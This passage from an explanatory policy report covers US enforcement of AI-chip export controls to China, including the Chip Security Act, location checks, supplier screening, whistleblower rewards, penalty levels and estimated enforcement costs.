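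Congress is close to requiring some form of checking. On December 8, 2026, negotiators released a text of the annual defense bill that includes the Chip Security Act. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee the next day and then to final votes in both chambers. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new export controls within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The president would then have to sign the bill.

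The act has support from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March, according to WTFVote's *Chip Security Act*. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) noted that Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the chip measures on December 3. The chip industry had opposed the act, but Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster, who supports the act, that the tracking requirements were technically feasible, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarized by Newsroom America.

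The act may not lead to location checks at all. Under the March version, Commerce would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, and it could choose among several. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier draft, listed these:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
- periodic certification by an American company that it still controls the chips;
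- location checks using a landmark server;
- other methods that Commerce accepts.

These mechanisms differ greatly in strength. If Commerce accepted a yearly inventory from every buyer, a smuggler could comply by filling in a form. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced. Rehman also objects to the long deadlines. If Commerce took the full year it would have to act, another year's worth of chips could leave without any mechanism. Commerce could avoid this by writing the requirement into new licenses for large orders now, since it can set license conditions without a new law.

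### Suppliers' checks

Suppliers already have a legal duty to check their customers. Nvidia and the server makers know who ordered what, who paid and who asked for technical support, so they can often see a suspicious pattern before BIS does. For example, if a server sold to a company in Penang needs a repair in Shanghai, that suggests it was smuggled.

This works only if suppliers lose more from a bad sale than they gain. A salesperson who earns a commission on $100 million of servers has a reason not to ask questions, and in the Supermicro case prosecutors accuse a co-founder of getting around his own company's compliance hold. Suppliers also depend on the government's lists of suspicious companies. In her letter, Warren complained that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List between October 2025 and late July 2026, and cited reports that it had held off on adding more than 100 companies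 flagged as security risks. A supplier that checked its customers against the Entity List could still have sold to any of those companies.

### Rewards for informants

Smuggling thousands of servers takes many people, including brokers, warehouse workers, accountants and whoever makes the replicas, and any of them could expose the scheme. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would encourage them to do so by paying for information about export violations and protecting those who provide it (Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026 (NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling*, 2026) and sent it to the House.

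Rewards for informants could be very large. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in big cases. If BIS did the same and collected a $200 million fine for a $100 million diversion, the informant would receive between $20 million and $60 million, more than most smugglers could pay a warehouse manager to keep quiet.

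A whistleblower's share of a fine is worth nothing if the government cannot collect the fine. Reporting an American server maker might make an employee rich, but someone who reports a shell company in Kuala Lumpur might get no money and have to leave the country. A fixed reward for information that leads to the recovery of chips would work better abroad, where most of the known diversion takes place.

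### Are the penalties too low?

Peters told Congress that civil penalties are too weak, comparing them with roughly $1.2 million per violation under the rules for arms exports. The maximum civil penalty is about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. The difference matters for cheap goods but hardly at all for AI servers, because three servers cost about $750,000 and the maximum fine for diverting them is already $1.5 million. In February 2026 BIS fined Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking tools, $252 million, the most the law allowed in that case.

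The chance of being caught is a bigger problem. If a company thought it had a one in four chance of paying a fine of twice the value of a sale, its expected fine would be half the sale's value. Server makers keep roughly a tenth of the price as gross profit, so an expected fine of that size ought to deter any company that American courts can reach. With a one in fifty chance, the expected fine falls to 4% of the sale's value, and a cynical manager might take the risk. Doubling the maximum fine would raise that only to 8%, still less than the profit. For a shell company with no American assets, the size of the fine makes no difference.

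Executives may fear prison more than fines. The defendants in the Supermicro case face up to 20 years, and BIS investigations led to 65 convictions for export violations of all kinds in fiscal 2025.

### What would better enforcement cost?

Commerce Secretary Lutnick told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Past figures support this, since the enforcement unit cost $87 million in fiscal 2025 and brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. But much of that income came from a few large cases, and it would fall if companies started obeying the rules. Revenue is also a poor measure of the unit's work because preventing a diversion earns the government nothing.

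The budget requests give a better idea of costs. BIS wants $151.9 million for 290 agents and about 40 officers abroad, or $460,000 each, and $308,000 for each of its 38 technical experts. At those rates, enforcement measures aimed at AI chips would cost roughly the following:

| Measure | Assumption | Yearly cost to the government |
|---|---|---|
| More licensing staff | 30 people at $308,000 | $9 million |
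| More officers abroad | 40 people at $460,000 | $18 million |
| Location checks | 200 landmarks at $20,000 each, 20 staff at $308,000 | $10 million |
| Office for informants | 10 staff at $308,000, rewards paid from fines | $3 million |
| Outside audits of 500 sites | $100,000 each, paid by operators | Very little |

Location checks and visits cost about the same. BIS would need 23 full-time officers, at about $10.5 million, to count the servers at all 500 sites once a year. For that money, location checks would test connected chips every day, but only officers could ask who was using the chips. BIS needs both, and it could send officers first to sites with chips that do not respond to location checks.

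Outside audits would add about $50 million a year to operators' costs, or $100,000 per site, and a single site may hold chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

The government's share comes to about $40 million a year, which is less than a quarter of the $179 million increase the administration has requested for enforcement and about 6% of the price of one order of 20,000 H100s. Congress would have to provide the money because export law bars BIS from charging license applicants. The $9 million for licensing staff should come first, because the other measures work best when BIS knows what it approved and for whom. More staff would also shorten waits, which would weaken the case for exempting the largest buyers.
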